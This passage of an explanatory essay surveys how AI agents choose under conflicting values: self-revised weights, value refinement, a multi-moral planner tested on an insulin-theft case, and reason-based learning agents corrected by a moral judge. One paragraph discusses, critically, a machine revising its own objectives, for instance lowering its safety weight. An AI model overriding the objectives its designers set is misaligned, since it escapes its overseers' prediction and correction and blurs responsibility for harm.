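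Suppose the robot could change its own safety weight. If it settled on 0.6, A would become the best option, and the robot would have reasons to act consistently in later choices. But we still need to explain why it settled on 0.6. If its designers wrote a rule for revising the weight, they determined the result indirectly. If it chose the weight at random, chance determined the result. If it had a higher objective that favoured 0.6, it was already a maximiser with a best option. Chang's theory has similar difficulty explaining why people commit to one thing rather than another, so this doesn't show that machines are worse off than people.

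Wang also considers the drawbacks of giving machines this kind of autonomy. A machine that can revise its objectives may stop pursuing those that people gave it, and its designers and users can no longer predict its behaviour from its original objectives. It may also be harder to hold anyone responsible. If the robot causes an accident after lowering its own safety weight, the designers can truthfully say that they never chose that weight.

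Limiting the changes would reduce these drawbacks. If the robot could choose only weights between 0.5 and 0.6, it could settle the choice between A and B, but it could not decide to ignore safety. Chang limits commitment in a similar way. But the designers would still make the most important decision, which is how far the weight may move.

### Looking for a better option first

Sometimes a machine can avoid choosing between two values by describing its options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models this as *value refinement*, in which an agent divides an act into more specific versions and evaluates each one.

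London and Mohseni first consider an agent with a single measure of value. Suppose its best option is worth 6 but includes two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 4. Once the agent distinguishes between them, it can choose the one worth 8. They prove that refining the best option has a positive expected benefit if refinement costs nothing, the agent thinks the versions might differ in value, and the option's current value equals the average value the agent expects to find. If refinement is costly and brings diminishing benefits, the agent should continue until the expected benefit of the next step is less than its cost.

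Another of their theorems applies to conflicts between two values. Suppose the robot would make a quarter of its trips through the quiet streets early, when they are empty, and the rest late. An early trip scores (8, 9) and a late one (8, 1), so the trips average (8, 3), the original scores for A. The early trip is at least as safe as every other option and faster than all of them, so the robot can choose it without deciding how much safety matters compared with speed. Sartre's student might similarly have looked for a way to resist the occupation while living with his mother.

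Refinement does not always help. If early and late trips were equally common and scored (8, 4) and (8, 2), the robot would still have to choose between safety and speed. Under the theorem, refinement has some chance of resolving the conflict, provided the agent's expectations sufficiently allow for results in which one version beats every other option. London and Mohseni call this condition mild, because an agent would have to know a great deal about its options to rule such results out. But the conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, and the chance could be tiny.

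Successful refinement gives the agent a best option and so removes its free choice. London and Mohseni summarise their advice as "refine, then maximize". The agent still affects what happens by deciding which options to examine more closely, but if it decides by comparing expected benefits and drawbacks, it is maximising there too.

### Machines that plan under moral conflict

Some planners are designed to act even when moral considerations conflict. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, which models actions with uncertain results and can include several moral theories. Stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, choose and rank the theories. They can rank two theories equally if they are unsure which matters more.

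The planner compares plans using a procedure that Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. For each way a plan might turn out, it checks whether there would be grounds for regret. Under a given theory, there are grounds for regret if another plan could have led to a better result and was also expected to be better when the choice was made. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it has reason to regret not trying to save lives, but it has no reason to regret doing the research, even if it fails, because the research was worth the risk.

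To calculate a plan's *non-acceptability*, the planner multiplies the number of these objections to each possible result by that result's probability, then adds up the products. It chooses the plan with the lowest total. If even that total is above zero, it treats the situation as a moral dilemma.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a case in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself.

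| Theories and their ranking | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule allowing stealing with compensation equal, Carla's welfare lower | Steal and leave the most money | 0.147 |

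When the stakeholders put one person first, their ranking determines the choice and the planner reports no dilemma. When they rank both people equally, the choice depends on how the planner counts objections, a method its designers chose. Kolker and colleagues attribute the lower score in the last row to Hal paying for the insulin, but Carla's welfare also ranks lower there, which could explain some of the difference.

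Counting objections also makes the result depend on how the stakeholders divide up their theories. If they split a theory against stealing into two nearly identical ones, a plan that involves stealing would face two objections instead of one. Stakeholders could therefore make a plan look worse without finding anything new wrong with it.

The planner considers only plans without randomness, partly for simplicity and partly because, according to Kolker and colleagues, randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. But their procedure can still produce ties. When only Hal's and Carla's welfare counts, leaving a lot of money and leaving a little are equally acceptable, so the theories permit both plans, although the planner has to return one.

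In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) design an agent that chooses at random. It learns to deliver packages across a narrow bridge by maximising rewards, but a set of moral reasons limits what it may do. If someone is drowning, it has a reason to rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it has a reason to wait, because crossing would push them into the water. Sometimes it can reach a drowning person only by crossing while someone else is on the bridge.

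If the agent has not learned which reason is stronger, it picks one at random. If it picks the reason to wait, it rules out moving onto the bridge and uses what it has learned about rewards to choose among its other actions. The agent therefore selects a moral reason at random and optimises only among the actions which that reason allows.

A *moral judge*, either a person or another program, then checks what the agent did. If the agent waited when it should have rescued the drowning person, the judge says so and gives the reason. From then on, the agent ranks rescuing above waiting and no longer has a free choice in that situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent developed from this design.

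The judge corrects the agent only after a mistake. If the judge thinks rescuing is right and the agent happens to pick rescuing, the judge gives no feedback and the agent doesn't learn the ranking. If the agent is equally likely to pick either reason, it has a one in eight chance of still having no ranking after three such situations. The agent also can't tell whether two reasons are unranked because nobody has corrected it yet or because neither is stronger. If the judge accepts both rescuing and waiting, the agent will keep choosing between them at random.
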